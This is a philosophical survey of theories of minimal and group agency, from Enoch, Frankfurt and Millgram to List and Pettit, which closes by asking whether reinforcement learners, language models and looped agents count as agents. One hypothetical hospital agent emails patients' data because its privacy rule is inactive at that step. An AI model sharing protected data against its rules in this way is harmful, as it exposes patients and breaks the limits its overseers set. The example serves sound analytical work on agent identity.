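In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch grants Korsgaard her account of action and asks why it should matter. Suppose that agents necessarily aim to constitute themselves. Someone could reply that she is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. She would still move about, get things and respond to what happens, but nothing she did would count as "action" in Korsgaard's sense. If she asks why she should care about that, repeating the definition doesn't answer her. Similarly, checkmate is part of the point of chess, but that gives you a reason to pursue it only if you have a reason to play.

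Constitutivists usually answer that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. For Korsgaard, choosing not to act is itself a kind of action. Ferrero, in a 2009 paper on the inescapability of agency, adds that asking whether you have reason to be an agent is already an exercise of agency, so you can't ask it from outside agency in the way you can ask whether to play chess from outside the game. Velleman similarly argues that someone outside agency couldn't ask for reasons at all.

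Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. This seems right about prisoners made to play chess, but it is less clear about agency, because the sceptic has to use the standards she is questioning to reason about them. Still, this answer to Enoch supports only the standards one needs in order to ask for reasons, and Jeremy can ask why he should study.

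Enoch uses the shmagent to challenge the authority of norms, not to define an agent, but it also matters for minimal agency. If something could choose, pursue its choices and correct its mistakes without aiming at unity, most people would call it an agent and conclude that the definition was too narrow. To avoid this, a constitutivist would need to prove that nothing can choose without unifying itself, and Garnett found that step incomplete.

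### Not caring which desire wins

Frankfurt described a creature close to a shmagent, the wanton, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from second-order volitions, which are desires to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. A wanton has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He does what he is most inclined to do and doesn't care which of his inclinations is strongest.

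Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to be free of it. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to be free of it, so when he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The wanton addict has the same two desires but no further preference about which one prevails, so he neither wins nor loses when one does.

The wanton may reason carefully about where to find the drug and how to pay for it, and he can see that two desires conflict. But he does not care what sort of desires should govern him. Frankfurt therefore denies that the wanton is a person, but still calls him an agent. He also counts young children and all non-human animals as wantons.

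Korsgaard can accept the animals as agents, since she thinks their instincts unify them. The adult wanton is harder for her. He has the self-consciousness that she says divides us, but he doesn't use it to unify himself. She could say that "do whatever I most want" is his principle, as it is Jeremy's. But the wanton needn't endorse that principle, and if doing what you most want is enough to have a principle, almost anything with desires has one. If she says he has no principle, she must deny that he acts when he plans his purchase, counts out the money and hands it over, which seems plainly false.

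### Could agents do better without unity?

These arguments all treat disunity as a misfortune, though one that agents can survive. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) argues that disunity over time can be a strength. He contrasts the unified agent of most recent philosophy with a segmented agent, whose life has well-organised stretches that no overall plan connects. A segmented agent differs from a fragmented one, whose life is disunified at every moment.

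Millgram thinks the best version of the view he rejects is Bratman's. On Bratman's view, a person's long-standing policies speak for her because they hold her together over the years. Millgram objects that what holds a thing together needn't speak for it. A book's cover holds the book together, but what is printed on the cover may not match what is inside.

His main argument starts from the claim that humans are "serial hyperspecializers", able to adapt very closely to one way of life and then, when it ends, to another. Fixed policies work well within a stable setting such as a profession, but nobody can have a well-considered policy for a change they couldn't have anticipated.

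Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, to ignore wild rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. He loses his post and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better, and the rumours are about what happens to people after their arrest. He ought to drop all three policies and leave, but none of them supports doing so. If a decision is fully his own only when it comes from his policies, then his decision to flee isn't fully his own. Millgram thinks the opposite is true, because by fleeing the professor is at last thinking for himself.

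One could reply that he only needed a broader policy, such as "in an emergency, stop and reconsider." Millgram answers that even if each situation has some policy that fits it, it doesn't follow that one policy fits them all. Researchers in artificial intelligence spent much of the 1980s looking for a set of rules for responding intelligently to any situation, and gave up. Even if such a policy exists, hardly anyone has adopted it.

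Less dramatic lives have segments too. A child's plans for getting through primary school would serve her badly at university, and nobody thinks she should have stuck to them. Millgram also mentions the Romantics' worry that a person with no inner conflict would never grow.

Millgram makes a good case that keeping to one's policies can be a failure of self-government, but the professor may have more unity than the example suggests. The professor presumably wanted to live and to protect his family long before 1933, and he leaves because he still does. Millgram could say that these concerns aren't policies and don't settle how to weigh a rumour against a supervisor's word. He would be right, but they still connect the man who taught philosophy with the man who boards the train. Millgram himself says that one lasting person holds the segments together, though he calls this a placeholder for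 an account still to come. Each segment also has considerable unity. His argument is therefore against requiring unity across a whole life, and it leaves open how much an agent needs over an afternoon.

In *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, a dissertation that Millgram supervised, Mosdell (2012) claims that no single theory can represent all the ways people act rationally. Like models of the human body, models of agency each get some features right by distorting others, and we can't simply join them together. Even if this is right, it wouldn't show that the agent is disunified, since anatomists also use separate models for the blood vessels and nerves of one body.

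### How much coherence does action need?

Incoherence can be more extreme than in any of these cases. Suppose a man's hand starts towards a cup, opens too soon, sweeps past and closes on air. Moving the cup makes no difference. He says that he is thirsty and then that he has never heard of water. If everything he did were like this, we would look for a neurological cause and stop asking what he was trying to do.

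Davidson thought there was a principle behind this reaction. He argued that we can credit someone with beliefs and desires only if we can make sense of most of them together, because a belief or desire gets its content partly from its connections with others. People can still make mistakes and contradict themselves, but to call them irrational we must already take them to be coherent in many other ways. To say that the smoker broke her resolution, for example, we have to suppose that she made one, that she wanted a cigarette and that she recognised the thing in her hand as a cigarette.

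A sceptic may object that this limits only what observers can tell, and that a creature could be acting in ways no one could make sense of. Davidson would deny that there are facts about what a creature believes or wants beyond what observers could tell. Even if he is wrong, it is hard to see what would make a creature's movements its actions, and not just events in its body, if nothing in them depended on any aim or on anything around it.

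The slime mould has no beliefs to interpret, but a simpler version of the requirement applies to it. "It went towards the food" is a good description only if the mould's movements vary regularly with food and light, and they do. Even the third food had a regular effect, since it affected most of the moulds in the same way.

This requirement covers short stretches of behaviour. Jeremy's movements have to fit together for the few minutes it takes him to walk to the bookshop, but his walk needn't fit with his studying. The woman who takes the $50 has to want it and see how to get it, and it doesn't matter that she ranked the $100 higher last week. To smoke on Monday, the smoker has to find her lighter and get the cigarette to her mouth, which she can do without keeping to what she decided on Sunday.

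## Can parts of an agent, or groups of agents, be agents too?

If a short stretch of coherent behaviour is enough to make something an agent, some agents may be smaller or larger than a person. Part of someone's life might be coherent enough, and so might the decisions of a committee. Both might also pass a test that required a richer kind of unity. Anyone who makes unity the test for agency has to accept that such things can be agents or explain why unity counts only inside a single body.

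### Three judges and a contract

A group can contradict itself even if none of its members does. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he behaved in a way that would break such a contract. The judges vote as follows:

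| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. A different pair of judges supports each premise, so only Judge 3 accepts both and finds the defendant liable. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, but not if it votes directly on liability.

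One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them, if the rule also has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent and include what follows from them.
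- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

A court of three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the court accepts a claim depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that the defendant isn't liable. So the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has to hold that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

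A group can avoid inconsistent judgments by giving up one of the conditions. Its members might talk until they can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Majority voting then gives consistent judgments if the number of members is odd. The group could also appoint one person whose judgments count as its own. Or it could vote on some questions first, usually the premises, and accept whatever follows from the results.

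### Keeping to earlier decisions

Most groups don't settle their premises and conclusions on the same day, but the problem can still catch up with them. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September, it has to decide whether to raise other spending. Suppose that it has ruled out borrowing and that its members think as follows:

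| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Member B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable budget, but if the party follows the majority every time, it will promise more of everything with no way to pay for it.

Pettit argues that any group with a purpose will run into this. To pursue its purpose, the group has to make judgments about what to do, and these build up into a record. Eventually the record will imply an answer to a new question, and the majority may prefer a different one. If the group goes with the majority, its actions can't all serve the same purpose, and nobody will take it seriously for long. It could drop old commitments whenever they got in the way, but then its commitments would be worth little. So it needs a procedure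 that often lets past judgments determine present ones, even against the current majority. Pettit calls this collectivizing reason.

Pettit thinks that a group with such a procedure has beliefs and intentions of its own. On his functional test, something has beliefs and intentions if it keeps them over time, revises them when the evidence changes and acts on them in ways that make sense, at least under favourable conditions. A group that collectivizes reason does all this. He admits that it is an unusual sort of subject. It can perceive and remember only through its members, its judgments are all yes or no, and it has views only on matters related to its purpose.

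The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that a group's beliefs are just those of all or most of its members. Pettit replies with the case of three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so each condition has two votes out of three. If the group decides by voting on the conditions, it accepts a sacrifice that every member opposes, so its judgment differs from theirs even though it can't exist without them.

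That is a good answer to Quinton, but it doesn't show that a group has to be consistent to act. The party with the impossible budget still prints leaflets and passes laws, and one could call it an agent acting badly, as we did the smoker. Pettit can reply that we recognise the smoker's lapse only because most of what she thinks and does fits together, and that majority voting doesn't guarantee even this much consistency for a group.

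But majority voting often produces consistent results. A party of like-minded people could follow the majority for years without contradicting itself. Whether the party has a mind of its own would then seem to depend on what it would do if a contradiction arose. Consistency also isn't enough to make a group a separate agent. If the members let one director make every decision, the group's judgments will be as consistent as hers because they are her judgments.

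### Agents of different sizes

List and Pettit assume that each human being is one agent and ask what happens when several of them come together. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) rejects this assumption. She holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity, that is, to resolving conflicts among a set of thoughts, accepting what follows from them and working out what would be best in light of them all. On her view, these thoughts form a single point of view and determine the agent's boundaries. They need not include all of one human being's thoughts, and they can include thoughts from more than one human being.

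Rovane's main example is a philosophy department designing a PhD programme. The professors could argue and then vote, but if a student asked why she had to take logic, they could only tell her how the vote went. So they instead collect every relevant consideration, whoever thought of it, and work out what these considerations support together. The resulting reasons may not match any one professor's reasoning. Rovane thinks the department has then literally deliberated as one agent.

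On Rovane's view, a professor's thoughts about the programme belong to the department's point of view, while her thoughts about her marriage and her research belong to another agent, one slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane calls this rational fragmentation and doesn't regard it as a failing, since each point of view can be perfectly rational. She allows an exception for a group like the political community that Rousseau described, which exists only to serve its members' ends. Each citizen can adopt the group's aims as a means to her own ends and remain undivided.

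List and Pettit, in a later book that Rovane quotes, call the idea of several independent voices in one person "little short of comic". A more specific difficulty is that a professor who knows that exams are in June will use this both in planning the programme and in booking a holiday, so the belief doesn't seem to belong to one point of view rather than the other. Rovane could answer that there are two commitments here. She says that to use a consideration in deliberating is already to make it one's own, so the department and the smaller agent could each adopt the same fact.

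Korsgaard argued that a human being must be unified at any given time because she has only one body to act with. Rovane replies that this confuses bodily coordination with having a single point of view. Even split-brain patients usually coordinate their movements, but this coordination is automatic, and animals that can't deliberate have it too. So it doesn't show that everything going on in one head at a given moment belongs to a single point of view.

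Rovane's account requires an agent to be committed to unity, but not to achieve it. On her view, people have a commitment as long as they are prepared to criticise themselves for failing to live up to it. If the smoker reproaches herself on Tuesday for smoking on Monday, Sunday's resolution and Monday's cigarette fall under one commitment, and she is one agent who failed. If nothing in her on Monday treated Sunday's resolution as relevant to what to do, there might be two agents.

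Rovane also sets no minimum duration for agents. How long an agent lasts depends on the project that gives it a reason to be unified. A career may call for decades of unity, while the department might need to deliberate as one for only a term. She thinks most adults in our culture take on projects that span a life, but she denies that anyone has to.

### Who makes the commitment?

A commitment seems to need an agent to make it, just as a promise does. If the agent has to exist first, the commitment can't create that agent.

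Rovane replies that the commitment is a feature of the thoughts themselves. For example, a professor might say that the department can't require two seminars in the first year because it has already agreed to keep that year light. In her reasoning, an earlier thought is something the present one has to fit, and the commitment consists of thoughts related in this way. If some further thing, such as a soul, made the commitment, it could do so only through thoughts about what the commitment required and which other thoughts it covered. Those thoughts would be enough for the commitment without the soul, so Rovane concludes that the soul would be "an idle wheel".

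This is convincing as far as it goes, because adding a soul doesn't explain anything. It is harder to see how the first such thought comes about. Rovane says that an agent is always "a product of effort and will", but whose effort produces the first one? On her account, every human being starts life rather like Frankfurt's wanton and gradually takes on projects that need more unity. But a toddler who stretches to reach a toy is already making an effort. Unless we deny that the toddler acts, something can act before it has any commitment to unity. Rovane is probably best read as describing rational agents, which can come in many sizes, rather than the minimum needed to act.

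### Accepting more strain now for less later

Richard Watson, in a 2023 essay in *Biological Theory*, asks when a whole is more of an agent than its parts. The parts of a system often pull against one another, which he calls frustration. How much agency the whole adds to that of its parts depends on how well it resolves these conflicts. Resolving them takes delayed gratification, because the system may have to give up short-term gains, or undergo more strain for a while, to reach a better state. Watson's answer therefore connects unity with temporal extension, and it can apply to cells and organisms because it doesn't mention commitments.

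Suppose that four violinists can each tune to a high pitch or a low one. Ann sits next to Ben, and Cal next to Dee, and a clash between neighbours causes a strain of 3. Ben and Cal can also faintly hear each other, so a clash between them causes a strain of 1. At first, Ann and Ben are high, and Cal and Dee are low:

| | Ann and Ben | Ben and Cal | Cal and Dee | Total strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
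| At first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cal retunes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dee retunes too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each player retunes only when doing so reduces their own strain, nobody retunes. Retuning would raise Cal's strain from 1 to 3, for example. The group can reach perfect tuning only by first making things worse.

None of the players has to plan this. Watson suggests that a system can learn from experience through changes in the relationships among its parts, without any reward for the system as a whole. Perhaps Ben and Cal have played together so often that a clash between them now causes a strain of 4. Cal then retunes because doing so leaves a strain of only 3, and Dee retunes to remove that. The group's knowledge of how to get in tune is in the way the players respond to one another.

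A temporary increase in strain isn't by itself a sign of agency. Shaking a jar of rice loosens the grains, which then settle more tightly than before. Watson can say that this happens because of the shaking and not because the rice has learned anything, since he wants the skill to belong to the system rather than come from its construction. But then an organism that inherits all its ways of resolving conflicts would seem to get little credit for them, which is a version of the worry about natural selection and bacteria.

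Watson doesn't strictly define an agent. If the four violinists never got in tune, the quartet would add nothing to their agency, but each would still be playing. A creature that presses a button and vanishes can't delay gratification, because it has no later gain to wait for. On Watson's view, it is at best a very limited agent, which leaves open whether it is an agent at all.

### Looking for a mathematics of agents made of agents

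Watson's proposal covers one aspect of how parts form a whole. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a general mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, as a corporation is made up of departments and people. Kulveit, who works on AI safety, wrote the piece as a conversation with the AI model Claude. For now, he uses Dennett's intentional stance as his test, so a corporation and its employees form a hierarchy of agents if it is useful to ascribe beliefs and goals to both. He says he has no satisfactory account of what makes the larger agent real.

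Kulveit wants a theory that represents agents at every level by the same type of mathematical object. It would also have to represent beliefs and goals, and describe conflicts between levels, such as a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. He doesn't know of any theory that does all this. He thinks active inference, which describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, is promising. He also hopes that the right theory would help explain what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, roughly how a system with conflicting values brings them into order.

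List and Pettit's framework meets the first requirement for one narrow purpose. It takes in sets of judgments and produces another set, which a larger committee could use in its own deliberations. But it covers only judgments, not goals or struggles between a committee and its members.

A reader's comment on *Hierarchical Agency* offers a toy model of when a coalition has an intention of its own. The model counts a decision as intended if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. One wins if the results match, and the other wins if they differ. If each believes the other will foresee and defeat any definite choice, each expects to lose by choosing heads or tails and to win half the time by tossing the coin. Tossing is then the single best choice for each player, so when both toss, each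 has an intention.

Now treat the pair as a single agent that chooses for both players. If *u* is how much the pair values each result, tossing both coins is worth

[*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)] / 4.

This average can't be higher than the largest of the four values, and the pair could get the largest value for certain by choosing its outcome directly. So whatever the pair wants, tossing both coins is never the single best choice. Two players who each have an intention can therefore lack a collective one.

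The model is easy to satisfy in other cases. If one player chooses heads and the other tails, the pair counts as having a collective intention, because an agent might have wanted that result. This holds even if the players have never met and are trying to beat each other. The model requires only that their choices could have served one aim, not that anything coordinated them. The comment calls the model extremely simplistic and suggests that a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents.

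### A committee, a queue and a family of cats

Whether a group counts as an agent can also depend on the definition of agency. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares Davidson's account with the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. Davidson's account requires language and a grasp of the concept of truth, so Tomczyk takes it to apply only to human beings. The three criteria of the 2009 definition don't mention minds. She argues that some groups meet them because the members draw up the group's rules by talking to one another, the rules then shape what the members do, and no outside designer has to supply the group's aims.

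The theorist John Mingers objects that a self-producing system makes its own components, as a cell does, whereas a committee doesn't make its members. Members can also leave at any time or sit on several committees at once, so it is hard to see how they could mark the committee's boundary. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the components of a social system are communications, not people. For example, the minutes of one meeting might lead to a letter, which might lead to an item on the next agenda. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from what people do. Tomczyk accepts that groups meet the definition only because their members are alive, but she doesn't think this rules groups out.

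Tomczyk also uses an example from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass. A queue can make a newcomer go to the back, which no one in it could do alone, and the people in the queue uphold this rule themselves. But she finds it hard to attribute a goal to a queue, so having an effect that none of its members could have alone isn't enough to make a group an agent.

Her argument also relies on some freedom in deciding where a system ends. The kitten in the 2009 paper isn't an agent when its mother moves it closer to warm it. But Fred Cummins points out that if we treat the whole feline family as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and he sees no reason why the family shouldn't count as an agent. Tomczyk agrees that researchers can draw these boundaries differently for different purposes. That makes it easier to count groups as agents, but it also makes agency depend on an observer again,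 which the definition was meant to avoid.

A group may even meet one definition but not the other. Pettit's committees express their judgments in language, with words that mean what their members mean by them. Rovane argues that nothing in Davidson's approach to interpretation restricts agents to single human beings, though Davidson assumed it did. So a committee with a good procedure, unified by the consistency of its judgments, may have intentions, but it fails the 2009 definition if an agent has to build and maintain its own parts. A honeybee colony is unified because its members keep one another alive. It rears its own workers and keeps itself fed and warm, so it has a better claim under the 2009 definition, but it has no concept of truth and no intentions in Davidson's sense.

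## Which of these criteria do artificial systems meet?

Artificial systems combine the features of agency differently from committees and bee colonies, because engineers can add goals, memory or means of acting one at a time. Three examples cover much of the range:

- A maze player is a program that steers a character through a video game. It learns by reinforcement, so it tries moves, receives points and adjusts its policy to earn more of them.
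- A large language model answers a single prompt. The model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Someone asks it which of two trains to catch, it replies, and the exchange ends.
- A looped agent is a language model inside a program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, such as booking a train ticket, carries out the commands the model writes, and adds the results and any stored notes to the next prompt. It repeats this until the task is done.

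| | Maze player | Single answer | Looped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence criterion | No | No | Only on a loose reading |
| Causal definition | While it is learning; disputed afterwards | Disputed | Probably |
| Unity at a time | One output, no clear standpoint | One output, standpoint disputed | One output, standpoint disputed |
| Lasting over time | Yes | Only while it writes | Yes, if we count the scaffold |
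| Planning | Looks ahead, but may settle nothing | Can write a plan but not carry it out | Depends on how it uses its notes |

Most of the disputes arise because a criterion has more than one reading.

### Could a program have its survival at stake?

The maze player fails the stakes clause because the program starts another game when its character dies. The language model fails it too, because its advice about trains doesn't affect whether it keeps running. But a looped agent may be able to delete its own notes or shut down the computer it runs on. Some of its choices would then affect whether it persists, so it would meet the persistence criterion as loosely as the thermostat in the unheated hut does. The tighter version of the criterion excludes all three systems because people maintain their parts, and the parts don't maintain one another.

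Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents. The 2009 definition, which Barandiaran helped to write, gives further reasons to agree, since a model's standards for a good answer come from its training and its users, and it does nothing until prompted. Running the model in a loop mainly reduces its dependence on prompts, because it can then keep acting for hours after one instruction.

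*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* also proposes a narrower sense of "agent", meaning something that things can be "up to". Whether a system meets this criterion seems to depend on which choice we ask about. The maze player's own policy determines which way the character turns, but which game it plays isn't up to it. The clerk who files papers by other people's rules is in a similar position.

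### What learning from reward adds

Another criterion is how a system acquired its behaviour. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with the right answers attached, as a spam filter does from emails that people have labelled. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, but Butlin thinks agency requires more.

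The maze player's moves affect what it meets next, whereas the spam filter's verdict on one email doesn't affect which email comes next, and its training improves each verdict separately. Suppose turning left earns 1 point and leads to a dead end, while turning right earns nothing at first but leads to 5 points two moves later. A system that learned only from immediate points would turn left. The maze player learns from the total, so it comes to turn right because of the later points. Butlin calls this sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs, and he thinks this kind of learning gives rise to goals. He is explicitly discussing minimal agency, and he thinks his account explains why spam filters and translation tools don't seem to be agents.

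This account includes a little temporal extension. If every game lasted one move, there would be no later inputs to influence, and Butlin's reason for calling the maze player an agent wouldn't apply, however well the player chose. The creature that presses a button because it likes the click is in the same position. So his argument better supports the claim that instrumental learning is sufficient for minimal agency than the claim that it is necessary.

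Whether a language model meets Butlin's criterion depends on how it was trained. A model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, and its training corrects each prediction separately. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Developers often then train the model by reinforcement, rewarding it for whole answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so its outputs affect its later inputs even within a single answer. By Butlin's test, a model with this further training may be an agent while it writes one reply, and a model without it may not be, even if both write the same reply.

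Training also matters under the causal definition, by which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone swaps the left and right buttons while the maze player is still learning, it will lose points for a while and then adapt. If they swap the buttons after its policy is fixed, it will keep pressing the wrong one. Like the thermostat, the trained player would therefore be an agent only together with the process that produced it.

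The language model is harder to classify. If the prompt includes the fact that the platform signs are the wrong way round, the model will probably give different directions, though the network is unchanged. Whether it has a new policy depends on whether "policy" means the directions or the rule that turns prompts into directions. The looped agent can also detect a change, because a failed command puts an error message in its next prompt, and it can then try something else. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' looser idea that an agent acts as if it is trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

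### An agent in some respects

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids giving each system a single verdict and scores it on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is a tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many situations, which Dung judges by Dennett's test.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone's intervention and, at a higher level, to rely on what one has learned.
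- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal. Even its minimal form requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which on Dung's proposal means having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

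On this scheme, a language model without tools can have the goal of predicting text accurately, but it lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy because it runs only when prompted and only produces text for people to act on. The maze player makes its own moves, but it has low efficacy because it affects only a virtual world.

Dung says one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. A model run in a loop plausibly has more agency than the same model answering one prompt. But the looped model may affect more of the world than the maze player while depending more on instructions, in which case neither has more agency overall.

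Dung also reports Butlin's argument that some reinforcement-learning systems act for reasons because they represent what would follow from each action and how good it would be. Dung replies that this is an advanced form of goal-directedness, since acting for reasons usually requires owning those reasons in some way. By either standard, acting for reasons is more than minimal agency, which for Dung requires only minimal goal-directedness. Planning therefore makes a system more of an agent in one respect, but a system can be an agent without it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, likewise suggests thinking of agency in several dimensions instead of seeking a canonical definition.

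The autonomy dimension is questionable, because a doctor who treats only the patients who come to her doesn't seem to be less of an agent for waiting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) handles this better by allowing that a system that acts only when told can still meet the minimum for agency. On this view, deciding whether and when to act is a further capacity. An assistant would need it to judge, for example, whether a warning from work should interrupt a family emergency.

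Engineers can also build the capacities of an agent as separate parts. A route-finding app, for example, plans journeys but has no destination of its own. In a looped agent, the goal may be a sentence in a text file, with a language model producing the plans, a database supplying information about the current situation, and other programs carrying out the actions. If someone replaces that sentence with the opposite goal, the same model will plan for the new goal. None of these parts seems to be an agent in the way the whole system might be.

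Ferreira argues that a system needs more than the right components, because it can store facts in memory and never retrieve them when they matter. He thinks perception, intent, a weighing of what matters, constraint and feedback must organise behaviour over time. His paper, from the company Wyrde AI, is theoretical and reports no experiments. It describes a real difference between having a memory and using it, but its standard is meant for useful assistants, and many animals might fail it.

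### Does an agent have to remember anything?

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep a record of its environment's state between interactions. A system that processes each input independently is "stateless" and doesn't qualify, which rules out a language model answering one prompt.

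Bent's reasons are practical. Researchers use "agent" for such different systems that their results are hard to compare, and the confusion can spread to public policy. Bent calls what the framework measures "agenticness" and says that it isn't meant to redefine agency in the philosophical sense. The proposal therefore gives no reason to think that minimal agency requires memory.

Even as a practical rule, requiring an agent to store information between decisions has an odd result. A chess program that reads the position afresh at each move can carry out an attack over twenty moves without storing anything in between, because the position shows nearly everything it needs. A system without memory can use its surroundings as a record of its progress, just as a builder can look at a half-built wall to see what is left to do.

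In a looped agent, the language model starts each step with no memory of the last one, and the scaffold puts the record of earlier steps into its prompt. Whether the agent is stateless depends on whether we count only the model as the agent or the whole loop. The model's stored parameters may stay unchanged for months, but that alone doesn't connect its decisions, because connected decisions require something from one step to affect the next.

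### A stored identity and one that governs a decision

Having a record isn't enough if it is missing when the agent acts. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, divides an agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, role and constraints. An ingredient is active at a step if it can affect the model's next output, for instance because it is in the text of the prompt. A rule stored in a database is inactive if it doesn't reach the model.

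Suppose that a hospital's looped agent goes by the name Alice, works as a data analyst and has a rule against sharing patients' names. Its scaffold brings up one ingredient at a time:

| Step | Name | Role | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| 2 | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| 3 | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If someone asks about its name at step 1, its role at step 2 and its rules at step 3, the agent can answer every question correctly. But if it has to decide at step 2 whether to email a spreadsheet of patients, it decides based on its role as an analyst, without its privacy rule.

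Perrier and Bennett define two scores for this. They divide an agent's history into short windows of steps. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which each ingredient is active at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all of them are active at the same step. If the hospital agent repeats its cycle and each window covers three steps, it scores 1 for weak persistence and 0 for strong persistence. Strong persistence can never be the higher of the two, because ingredients that are active together are each active. In logical notation, with ◇ for "at some step in the window",

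◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

An agent can retrieve and report a stored identity, but that identity governs a decision only if it affects what the agent does. Likewise, a smoker who resolved on Sunday to quit can still recite her resolution on Monday, but that doesn't show that it influences her when she reaches for the lighter.

Perrier and Bennett prove that the gap can occur, but not how often it does. Their definition of "active" may also be incomplete, because training, as well as the prompt, can affect a model's decisions. A model might withhold patients' names when its prompt contains no rule against sharing them, or share them despite such a rule. Strong persistence therefore suggests that an identity could govern a decision, but showing that it does would require an experiment, such as removing the rule and seeing what changes.

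The hospital agent still does one thing at each step, so it has unity at a time if that means having one output. If it means deciding from a standpoint that includes all its commitments, the agent lacks it at step 2. Swanepoel and Corks (2024) set a higher standard in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*. They borrow Ruth Chang's example of someone with equally good reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist, who can settle the matter by making her secret love of sequins her reason to choose the trapeze. They count this ability as a hallmark of agency and argue that AI systems lack it. In some systems, for example, several networks vote, and designers avoid ties between two options by using an odd number of networks. But a bee swarm can settle a tie at random, as can a person choosing between two identical tins, so the ability to commit oneself to a reason looks more like a mark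 of autonomy than of minimal agency.

Planning raises the same question about stored and active records. Suppose that on Monday the looped agent writes a note to take the Saturday train. If later prompts include the note, and the model then rejects trains on other days without comparing them, the note does much of what Bratman says an intention does. By a functional criterion, it doesn't matter that the intention is in a file. If later prompts omit the note, or the model reconsiders the choice at every step, the agent has a record of a plan but no stable intention. The single answer may contain an excellent plan, but the exchange ends before the model could follow it. The maze player has learned values that reflect distant rewards, which Dung counts as minimal planning, but it may choose afresh at every move.

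### Do models give the same answer twice?

If a system has a stable preference, it should usually make the same choice when the same question comes up again. Hägele and colleagues ran models at least 30 times on each question. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess". They split the error into two parts:

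error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. *Incoherence* is variance divided by total error. For example, suppose that two models each try 30 times to write code that passes one test, and that a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

| | Passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
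|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Model A nearly always fails, so its errors are consistent. Model B rarely fails, but nearly all of its error comes from variation between runs.

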